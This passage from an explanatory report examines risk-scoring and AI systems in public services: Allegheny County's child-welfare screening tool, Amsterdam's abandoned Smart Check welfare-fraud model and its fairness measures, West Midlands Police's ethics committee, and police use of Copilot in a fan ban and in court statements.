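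In one case the researchers observed, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11 out of 20. The caseworker recommended investigating because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and untreated dental problems, and said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough. In another case, the score was 20 because the family had a long history with county services. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home.

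Staff also judged whether old records still mattered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant. Staff considered callers' motives too. In one case, a divorced couple had reported each other three times, none of the reports had been substantiated, and the caseworker believed they were retaliatory.

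Most of the staff believed the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they could afford private ones. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so correcting for it would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended that. Five caseworkers did intend it, saying they considered race because biased reporting could distort the information they received, while other staff said they never looked at race.

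These beliefs were partly guesswork, because staff could not see how the tool reached a score. One caseworker said being on welfare raised a family's score. By then the tool had not used benefit records for more than two years. The county had also said that under the earlier version, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The caseworker may still have been roughly right, since families on benefits also tend to appear in other public records. But a worker who adjusts for a fault the developers have already removed can introduce a new error.

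The interviews are also imperfect evidence about the decisions in the table. Staff were explaining choices made three to five years earlier with a different version of the tool, and the researchers had already shown them the disparity figures.

Research on a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, avoids some of these problems because it uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, much as staff in Allegheny did. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but did not object to such tools in principle. Their reasons for disagreeing could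 reflect good judgement or be a convenient way to dismiss any unwelcome score, and we cannot tell which from the reasons alone.

### Accurate at predicting what?

Cheng and colleagues originally reported a trade-off between accuracy and racial equality. The tool alone would have made accurate decisions for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using it, but its racial gap was larger. With the corrected data, accuracy was 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for staff using it, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. There may still be a trade-off, but these studies do not establish one.

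Their measure of accuracy has deeper problems. It counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. But the decision itself affects these outcomes. As one caseworker observed, only the agency can remove children, so its involvement raises the chance of removal. And if staff screened out a family that the tool would have flagged for investigation, nobody can know what the investigation would have led to.

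Staff also disputed that these outcomes measure danger. A second report may come from a vindictive neighbour or concern an unrelated problem. Some children enter foster care after a conflict with their parents that involved no abuse, and some children at risk are never placed in care. When deciding, staff asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the child was often alone and whether a caregiver was using drugs. Cheng and colleagues compare judging staff by the tool's outcomes to scoring players on a game they are not playing.

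This criticism is strong, but it does not make the tool's predictions worthless. The developers meant the tool to draw attention to long-term risk, which screeners concerned with immediate safety might neglect. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that children with higher scores have more hospital stays for injuries, an outcome the agency does not control. Still, Dare and Gambrill's case for using "the most accurate" instrument needed evidence about harm to children, and most of the accuracy figures measure how well the tool predicts what the agency and its callers did.

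### Evaluations up to 2026

The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, is much more favourable to the tool. It covers 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores it shrank by 6 points, about two thirds of the original difference. The racial gap in removals within three months roughly halved, but this result is only weakly significant in the more demanding analysis, which used abuse reports as a control group.

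This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people reduced the disparity in the tool, because the two studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced. More Black families have high scores, so following the tool in every case would widen the overall gap. But staff had been more likely to investigate Black families than white families with the same score, and the high-risk rule reduced that difference. Staff and the tool may each have corrected some of the other's bias.

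If so, the default rule matters at least as much as the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the benefit among families to whom the rule applied, and warn that a tool without such a rule may have different effects. Cheng and colleagues had cautioned that the same rule could discourage useful disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures also support that concern, since staff investigated most of the families the tool had flagged by mistake.

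Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at errors. The share of reports that staff screened out but that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. But in the highest-risk group, more investigations ended without a removal within six months. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether those families received help or only a visit.

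Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose that they still work with the county. Their data are also old, and cover only three months of the model they describe as the latest version, which came into use in July 2019. The narrower gap lasted among the highest-risk reports, but the gap across all reports narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again.

A Stanford team under contract to the county evaluated a later period, October 2019 to March 2021. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the results. Staff investigated high-risk children more often than before the tool and low-risk children less often. The racial gap in investigations was 32% smaller, but this change was not statistically significant, and the pandemic complicated the comparison.

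The county points to a "striking alignment" between this evaluation, an earlier version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, and a trial in Colorado. Two of the three use Allegheny's records, so they are not fully independent. The trial is stronger evidence about cause and effect because researchers randomised which workers' decisions were made with access to a score. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports on the trial, found that access to the score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4% of the children in the Colorado setting were Black, whereas about half of the reports in Allegheny involved Black children.

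The tool remains in use. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older version described it as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the model predicts. A supervisor who thinks a score of 20 predicts harm has more reason to defer to it than one who knows it predicts removal from home.

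## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Allegheny County still uses its child-welfare scores, but in 2023 Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, a risk-scoring model for welfare applications, after one pilot on real applicants. The city had asked privacy officials, consultants, academics and welfare recipients to review the model, and they disagreed sharply. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it. MIT Technology Review's article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), draws on interviews with officials and critics. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

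Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### What the model did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. In more than half of these cases, investigators find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

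Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

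The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which features of an application were associated with problems. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56.

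The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's savings, for example, had raised the score. With many other kinds of model, nobody can separate the inputs' effects so neatly. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* explains that such models are preferable because people can judge whether a decision rests on correct assumptions.

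Staff reviewed each flagged application before it could be rejected. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public description of Smart Check, describes three steps. One enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. If the first employee disagreed with the flag, the application went back to ordinary processing, so not every wrong flag led to a home visit. Staff could also send unflagged applications for investigation.

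### Approval from consultants and privacy officials

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The city also carried out impact assessments covering data protection and human rights. Like the ethicists in Allegheny, these reviewers assessed a design rather than a working system, so they could not know how it would treat real applicants.

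Academic advisers were more cautious. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations could repeat the caseworkers' biases, a concern also raised in Allegheny. The training data had other faults. Over half of the applications were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%, and the city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

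The most critical adviser was Hans de Zwart, a former gym teacher who had led the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and became a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. He had been commenting on the city's AI systems for nearly two years when the Smart Check plans arrived in February 2023, and he thought their problems were "unfixable". He could read the city's documentation and address officials and the city council, but he had no power to stop the project.

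### The welfare recipients' objection

Much earlier, the city had consulted the people it planned to score. Its Participation Council, which had up to 15 members drawn from welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Smart Check team gave the Council a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the model's purpose, data, inputs and bias analysis. Members asked questions and then deliberated among themselves.

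Two further meetings did not persuade the Council. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was processing people's data without transparency or democratic control, and that all this was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

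The developers removed age and some other inputs, but the city went ahead with the model. The Council could therefore change the model but not block it. Its members had no training in machine learning, but they spotted a questionable input because the team had explained the inputs clearly enough.

Officials had a serious case for continuing. Like the ethicists in Allegheny, they compared the model with the staff already making these decisions. If the model could find the same problems while troubling fewer honest applicants, refusing to use it would also harm welfare recipients. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

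De Koning may have been right about the outcome. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports on a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. But emotion does not explain the Council's objection well. Henk Kroon, who works for a union of welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that their mistakes would become harder to correct. He was predicting how an office would behave, and welfare recipients have relevant experience of that.

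The Council's argument from the 3% figure is more mixed. Caseworkers already screened every application, so the model would not have put honest people under suspicion for the first time. However, false alarms are hard to avoid when fraud is rare. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that wrongly flags just 5% of the others will flag about 49 honest applicants, more than the 30 fraudulent ones. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so its task was somewhat easier than in this example.

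The two sides also asked different questions. Officials asked whether the model would be fairer than caseworkers, which a test could show, while the Council asked whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all. A good test result could have weakened the Council's claim that the model added little, but not its claim about rights.

### Bias in the first version

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous eleven months. Investigators then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

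The model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, and its type was chosen because people could read it. But reading it would not have revealed the size of these differences, because they arose from how seemingly neutral inputs varied between groups. The analysts had to count the errors for each group, which meant keeping nationality data that the model was not allowed to use.

They ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

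The team then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications without that label. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and the label, so inputs that reflected nationality became less useful for predicting it.

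This worked for nationality, since the wrong flags now fell almost equally on both groups. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, which remained.

### Why fairness measures conflict

To say that the reweighted model was fair, the city first had to choose a measure. It chose the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Another common measure is the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags in a group that are wrong:

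false positive share = wrongly flagged / all applicants

false discovery rate = wrongly flagged / everyone flagged

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 applications in A and 200 in B need investigating. The model correctly flags 60% of these in each group, so 60 in A and 120 in B. It also wrongly flags 60 people in each group.

The false positive share is 60/1,000, or 6%, in both groups, so the model is fair by the city's measure. But the false discovery rate is 60/120, or 50%, in group A, and 60/180, or 33%, in group B. A flagged application from group A is therefore more likely to lead to a needless investigation than one from group B.

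To make flags equally reliable, the city could let the model wrongly flag 120 people in group B, since 120/240 is also 50%. But then 12% of group B would be wrongly flagged, compared with 6% of group A. If the model flags anyone wrongly, it can satisfy both measures here only by finding the same number of real problems in each group, which would mean finding 60% of them in group A but only 30% in group B.

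The same thing happened in Amsterdam. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

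The first three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was biased against Dutch applicants. Reweighting narrowed the gap in the second row and widened the one in the fourth.

The city argued that the false discovery rate mainly measures efficiency, whereas the false positive share reflects how the burden of needless investigations falls on different groups. Favoring the false positive share is reasonable, but it is a moral and political choice. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, complained that politicians had never settled such questions, including what bias is and when profiling is justified. Officials told the city council about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work.

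De Zwart also warned officials in a letter that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants overall but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that the city would struggle to detect this. Lighthouse Reports later found a bias of this kind, which the city had not checked for. Even before reweighting, the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The Council might have suggested testing for bias against parents, since its member Anke van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare, but it had withdrawn from the project before the test in May 2022.

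### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Unlike the earlier tests, this test could lead to real investigations. The nationality bias that reweighting had removed returned in the opposite direction, and so did the bias between men and women. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

| Who screened the applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
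|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version of the model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs, so it failed at the job the city built it for. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the model was trained on data in which problems were far more common than in real life. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and nobody has identified its cause.

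The city's own summary, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable than Lighthouse's account. According to the summary, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse based its account on figures the city had calculated, so the two should agree more closely than they do.

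The word "inconclusive" is probably fair, at least for the difference between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 80 people. A rate 22% higher among women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, 18 more than the men. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the city would have needed around 6,400 applications. De Koning's team asked for another 12 months of testing, which might have been about enough.

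The pilot's design also made its results harder to interpret. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. MIT Technology Review, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. A better pilot would have assigned applications at random to the model or to a caseworker, then had investigators judge the flagged applications without knowing which method had flagged them. Investigators should also have checked a random sample of unflagged applications to find what each method missed.

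Still, a live pilot can reveal problems that no review of documents can. Applicants change, the mix of cases differs from the training data, and a correction that works on old applications may not work on new ones. Reweighting had passed its developers' test but failed within months of real use. However, during the pilot, real applicants faced investigations because of an unproven model, despite objections from the body that represented them.

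The journalists could examine the pilot because Amsterdam was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city released its models and documents at once, whereas getting similar material elsewhere had taken months or years. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that officials ran, returning only totals for each group. This arrangement depends on trusting the officials' results. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

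### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city and its council to end the project, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not meet its condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink later told council members that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". In April 2024 the city council agreed with the decision.

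The city stopped the project because the pilot's results were bad. The Council had warned of discrimination more than a year earlier, and de Zwart had explained why reweighting might not remove it, but the city continued while its own tests looked good. The critics probably still made a difference, because they had made clear that a biased model would be politically damaging. Groot Wassink, who had the power to stop the project, expected criticism if he continued it.

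Requiring certainty is hard to defend as a general standard, since no test, however large, can rule out discrimination completely, and the caseworkers would not have met that standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described the outcome as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Van der Vliet did not dispute that caseworkers discriminated, and said the Council had always acknowledged it. The stronger reason for stopping was that the model had not shown a clear benefit over the caseworkers. It flagged more people, found problems at about the same rate and may have been just as biased.

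The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

### Since the pilot

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate. In March 2025 Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. The Participation Council has not existed since 2024. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the statement that the model is better than a staff member at identifying which applications need investigating.

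The city has also tried to make welfare easier to get. Gemeente.nu's *Amsterdam komt met garantieknop voor mensen die bijstand verlaten* describes a six-month trial of a faster application process called "welfare in one day", which began in November 2023. People who leave welfare for a job and lose that job within six months can also return to benefits directly.

Amsterdam also uses welfare software for other purposes. One system in the Algorithm Register's *Support income settlement assistance OIB* entry retrieves recipients' income data so that they no longer have to fill in a paper form. Another, for self-employed people, automatically grants about 5% of applications when the answers match official records, according to the register. Errors in these systems can still hurt people, but the systems' purpose is closer to what de Zwart suggested, an algorithm to find people who are entitled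 to welfare but have not applied.

The objection in principle remains. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and urged public bodies to stop using such systems before any ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Amsterdam's rules for other AI systems raise the more practical question of what makes a human in the loop effective in a city office, which is the subject of Drimble's *Amsterdam zet ambtenaar in-the-loop* (2026). Smart Check had three employees between a flag and a decision, work instructions against automation bias, and staff training. These safeguards could help an applicant whom the model had wrongly flagged but, like case review elsewhere, were unlikely to expose the bias against women.

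## Ethics committees for police models and for research grants

Amsterdam's Participation Council could urge the city to drop its fraud model but could not force it to. The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area in England, has no veto either, but it is much better equipped. It has met at least quarterly since 2019, has seats for data scientists as well as local residents, and publishes most of its papers. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has a power that both bodies lack, because researchers who apply to certain grant programmes get no money until they complete it.

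### A committee that can only advise

West Midlands Police's Data Analytics Lab builds models from police records. An ethics committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees it. According to West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee typically includes two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four residents of the region, who need no particular qualifications. A human rights group, a crime-prevention organisation, the force and the commissioner's office also supply members. Members receive expenses but no pay. A data scientist must attend for a meeting to be valid, so the other members always have someone to explain the methods.

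The committee can advise approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information before deciding. Once a model is in use, the committee can advise the force to continue as before or make changes.

The chief constable and the commissioner must consider this advice but need not follow it. If they don't, they must tell the committee and ordinarily explain why. The committee's power comes mostly from the fact that the public can often see when they have gone against its advice, because the force and the commissioner publish the briefing papers, minutes and advice unless there is a reason for secrecy.

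The police also control what reaches the committee. The force's executive team approves each proposal before the committee sees it, and in exceptional cases the chief constable can withhold a sensitive one. The 2019 rules limited the committee to the Lab's work.

### The serious-violence model

In November 2019 the committee considered a model from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office project that West Midlands Police led for a group of forces. The model gave people already known to the police a risk score, meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next 24 months. Its inputs included a person's past offences, how often they had been a victim of crime or appeared in intelligence reports, and their links to people charged with serious violence. The designers left out ethnicity, gender and location.

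West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), which contains the project team's submission, described the model as "nearly ready for operationalisation". The team had trained it on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015–16. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 74% for West Yorkshire and 54% for the West Midlands, so 46 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands would not have gone on to commit the offence. The team thought this acceptable because nobody can predict crime perfectly and officers would treat the score as only one source of information. It expected wrong forecasts to have "minimal impact on individual rights".

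The team then found a coding error in its definition of the training data. Matt Burgess reported in WIRED in August 2020 that accuracy fell to 14–19% for the West Midlands and 9–18% for West Yorkshire after the team fixed the error. If these figures also measure precision, at least 81 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands would have been flagged wrongly.

The committee did not find the error. Like the two ethicists Allegheny County commissioned for a one-off review, its members had read a description of the model rather than its code. According to that description, the data had no significant quality problems. Even the data scientists on the committee could hardly have found the error from the description alone.

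The committee's response was still useful. In March 2020 it asked for more information instead of approving or rejecting the model, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a record of members' comments and police replies. One member warned that an inaccurate model could have led to coercive action against people the police had no reasonable basis to suspect. Another asked why the team was already looking for other uses for the model before it understood why this one had failed.

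The committee advised the team to consider whether police data leave out too much of what leads to violence for any model of this kind to work. Members could ask this without seeing any code, and it was probably more important than asking how the error had happened. Correcting the code brought the model closer to passing verification, but the model plainly failed validation because it was unfit to pick out individuals.

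The project team welcomed the comments about the limits of AI in predicting violence and said it would make the model more of an aid to existing decisions. According to Burgess, the committee's members later unanimously rejected the model. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) records that the serious-violence work was on hold by November 2021.

In 2023, the Lab proposed another project on serious violence and recognised that police data might not be enough to produce a valid model. The committee gave much the same advice as it had three years earlier, recommending that the Lab study existing research on what precedes serious violence before attempting a model (West Midlands PCC, 2023).

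### Asking for plainer numbers

In March 2020 the committee also considered an NDAS model for finding signs of modern slavery in police records. One member took the results to mean that the model would correctly identify 60 of every 100 cases, and worried that officers would overlook the rest. The team replied that 60.6% was the model's recall, and that the "actual" share of slavery cases it failed to identify was 17.02%.

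The reply contradicts itself. Recall is the share of real cases that a model finds, so a recall of 60.6% means the model missed 39.4% of slavery cases. The 17.02% may be the missed cases as a share of all the records in the test, including those unrelated to slavery. The member who worried about missed cases understood the figure better than the reply suggested.

The committee asked the team to present future results as numbers of people, showing how many the model would flag in a population of a given size, how many of those flags would be wrong, and how many real cases it would miss. The team had suggested this format after a member complained about technical terms. This format lets someone with no statistical training see both kinds of error, and it would have made the confusion over the 17.02% much easier to notice.

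The committee had mixed success with its other requests. It advised the team to go ahead with minor amendments and recommended an advisory group of outside experts on slavery. The team said it had begun working with an anti-slavery charity and would approach the office of the national anti-slavery commissioner. But it would not promise that immigration authorities would never receive information from the model, and it saw no reason to seek legal advice from outside the police.

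### Did the advice change projects?

The committee's minutes show what it asked for, and other documents sometimes show what happened next. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020) covers a July 2020 meeting at which members considered several projects. West Midlands Police (2023) later disclosed which of two of these models it was using. West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes the committee's more recent work and gives its current name.

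| Project | Committee's advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting violence from reports of community tension | None needed (2020) | The Lab had already dropped it as too inaccurate |
| Predicting where knife crime will occur | More information needed (2020) | In use from March 2023, after further review |
| Predicting where violent crime will occur | More information needed (2020) | Not in use in 2023 |
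| Scoring individuals for serious violence | More information needed (2020) | On hold by November 2021 |
| Finding modern slavery cases | Approve with minor amendments (2020) | Committee supported putting it into use |
| Chatbot for non-emergency calls | Several concerns (2024/25) | In use, with changes |

The chatbot is the clearest example of advice changing a system. Members were concerned that callers might not realise they were talking to a machine, and the force added a notice telling them. Members also asked what would happen to callers who struggled with the language or had a real emergency. The redesigned system lets callers bypass the chatbot and speak to a person. Someone with experience of vulnerable callers can anticipate these problems without knowing how the chatbot works.

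The committee wanted to know how the Lab had checked the knife-crime data for bias and what officers would do in the places the model identified. The same predictions could lead to extra youth workers or extra stop-and-search, which would affect residents very differently. The force did not use the model until almost three years later, but we cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the delay, or of the final design, was due to the committee.

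It is also hard to measure what the committee prevents. The Lab may drop a weak idea because it expects difficult questions, and no minutes would record that. The Lab might also have made some of the recorded changes without being asked.

The research on the committee's influence is not independent. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence* used 26 interviews and other methods to study the committee's effect. In *Bridging the gap*, Marion Oswald, a Northumbria University professor who chaired the committee, presented the findings of a report evaluating its work. As chair, she knew the committee well but was badly placed to judge whether it made a difference. The panel's annual report cites praise from a 2024 report by three universities, including Northumbria, which appears to be the same research.

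An outside researcher could do better by comparing the advice on each model with the version the force finally used. This would not be a huge task, since West Midlands Police said in a December 2025 disclosure that it was using four machine-learning models.

The committee's link to senior officers also seems to have weakened. A detective chief superintendent attended the July 2020 meeting. In March 2024, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), the chair had to ask whether a senior police representative would come to future meetings, although the 2019 rules gave the force a seat. Advice is less likely to change anything if nobody at the meeting has the authority to act on it.

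### Why general-purpose AI is harder to review

All but one of the projects in the table were narrow tools, each built for a single task. General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, can attempt almost any task a user describes. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the usual forms of review fail for such systems.

To make a narrow tool work, they argue, developers must define the task, collect examples with known answers and count the model's errors, which also gives reviewers something to examine. This work takes time and specialist staff, so a police force can build only a few tools, and a committee can keep up with them. With general-purpose AI, an officer can start a new use by typing a sentence, and nobody has to define success or measure errors first.

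Relins and Birks then discuss four things that reviewers normally check. Accuracy becomes hard to define because a summary of a case file can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Bias may lie in the choice of words, for instance if a model describes the same behaviour as "aggressive" in people from one ethnic group and "distressed" in people from another. Explanations are unreliable because a chatbot can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced its answer. Responsibility becomes unclear when a model does the analysis that an officer used to do.

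Relins and Birks are particularly critical of relying on a human in the loop. An officer can combine a risk score with facts that the model did not have, but can be sure that a finished analysis is right only by redoing it, and then the model has saved no time. They conclude that police forces cannot have both the full productivity gain and meaningful human oversight.

This argument is too broad, because checking is often much quicker than writing. An officer can confirm a date or a quotation in seconds, even if the report would have taken hours to write. The argument is much stronger for omissions, since an officer who has not read the case file cannot know what the summary left out.

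Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where they are available and pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks. They also want an independent national body with the power to decide which uses may go ahead. They think scattered advisory boards lack the expertise to judge suppliers' claims.

### The match that never took place

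West Midlands Police had already provided a test of this argument. In autumn 2025 it supplied material supporting a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a Europa League match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police* records that the material referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had not taken place. The false information came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. Chief Constable Craig Guildford acknowledged this in a letter to MPs in January 2026. He had previously understood that the information came from a Google search.

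The ethics panel does not appear to have reviewed this use of Copilot. Its annual report for 2024/25 lists the main projects it considered, including the call-handling chatbot and software for analysing video, but not Copilot. This is not conclusive, since the list is incomplete and covers the year before the ban. But the panel reviews projects that the force brings to it, and an officer's question to a chatbot about a football match is not such a project. The panel met every few months and was unlikely to discover that Copilot was the source if the chief constable did not know.

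The case therefore supports Relins and Birks's point that new uses spread easily, but not their claim that people cannot check the output without redoing the work. Nobody checked whether the two clubs had played each other, although any list of fixtures would have given a definite answer.

The call-handling chatbot also complicates the argument. Relins and Birks would count it as general-purpose AI if it runs on a large language model, however narrow its job. Yet the panel improved it, because the force presented it as a project with a defined purpose and a design that could still change. The improvements mostly concerned how the system treated callers, so they are not evidence of how often it misunderstands a caller or gives bad advice. Relins and Birks think nobody yet knows how to answer that kind of question properly.

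### Court statements and a pause

*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a later case that involved no false fact. A police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Copilot and asked it for a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. The officer told Copilot to aim for the highest sentence and the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The prosecution relied on the statement at sentencing. The offender received 44 months in prison and later raised this use of the statement when seeking permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal criticised the practice in September 2026.

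In this case, the human in the loop caused the problem. The statement drew on what the victim had said, so checking each fact against the transcript might have revealed little. An ethicist could have seen what was wrong just by reading the officer's instructions, but no ethics committee routinely sees such instructions. A force could give its committee, along with proposals for new projects, a random sample of what officers type into chatbots, with personal details removed.

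Police forces have responded by restricting some uses. In June, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that forces in England and Wales had paused using AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. In October, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) described an instruction to forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing these statements. These restrictions are much narrower than the pause Relins and Birks want, which would cover all operational use of general-purpose AI in policing.

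Other forces are also turning to outside experts. Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reported in November that independent experts would examine the AI that Cambridgeshire police use, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust. The panel will probably miss everyday chatbot use if it must wait for the force to bring it proposals and can't look for itself. Ten days after that report, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that they would investigate how police use new technology and whether the technology delivers the promised benefits.

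### What research ethics boards leave out

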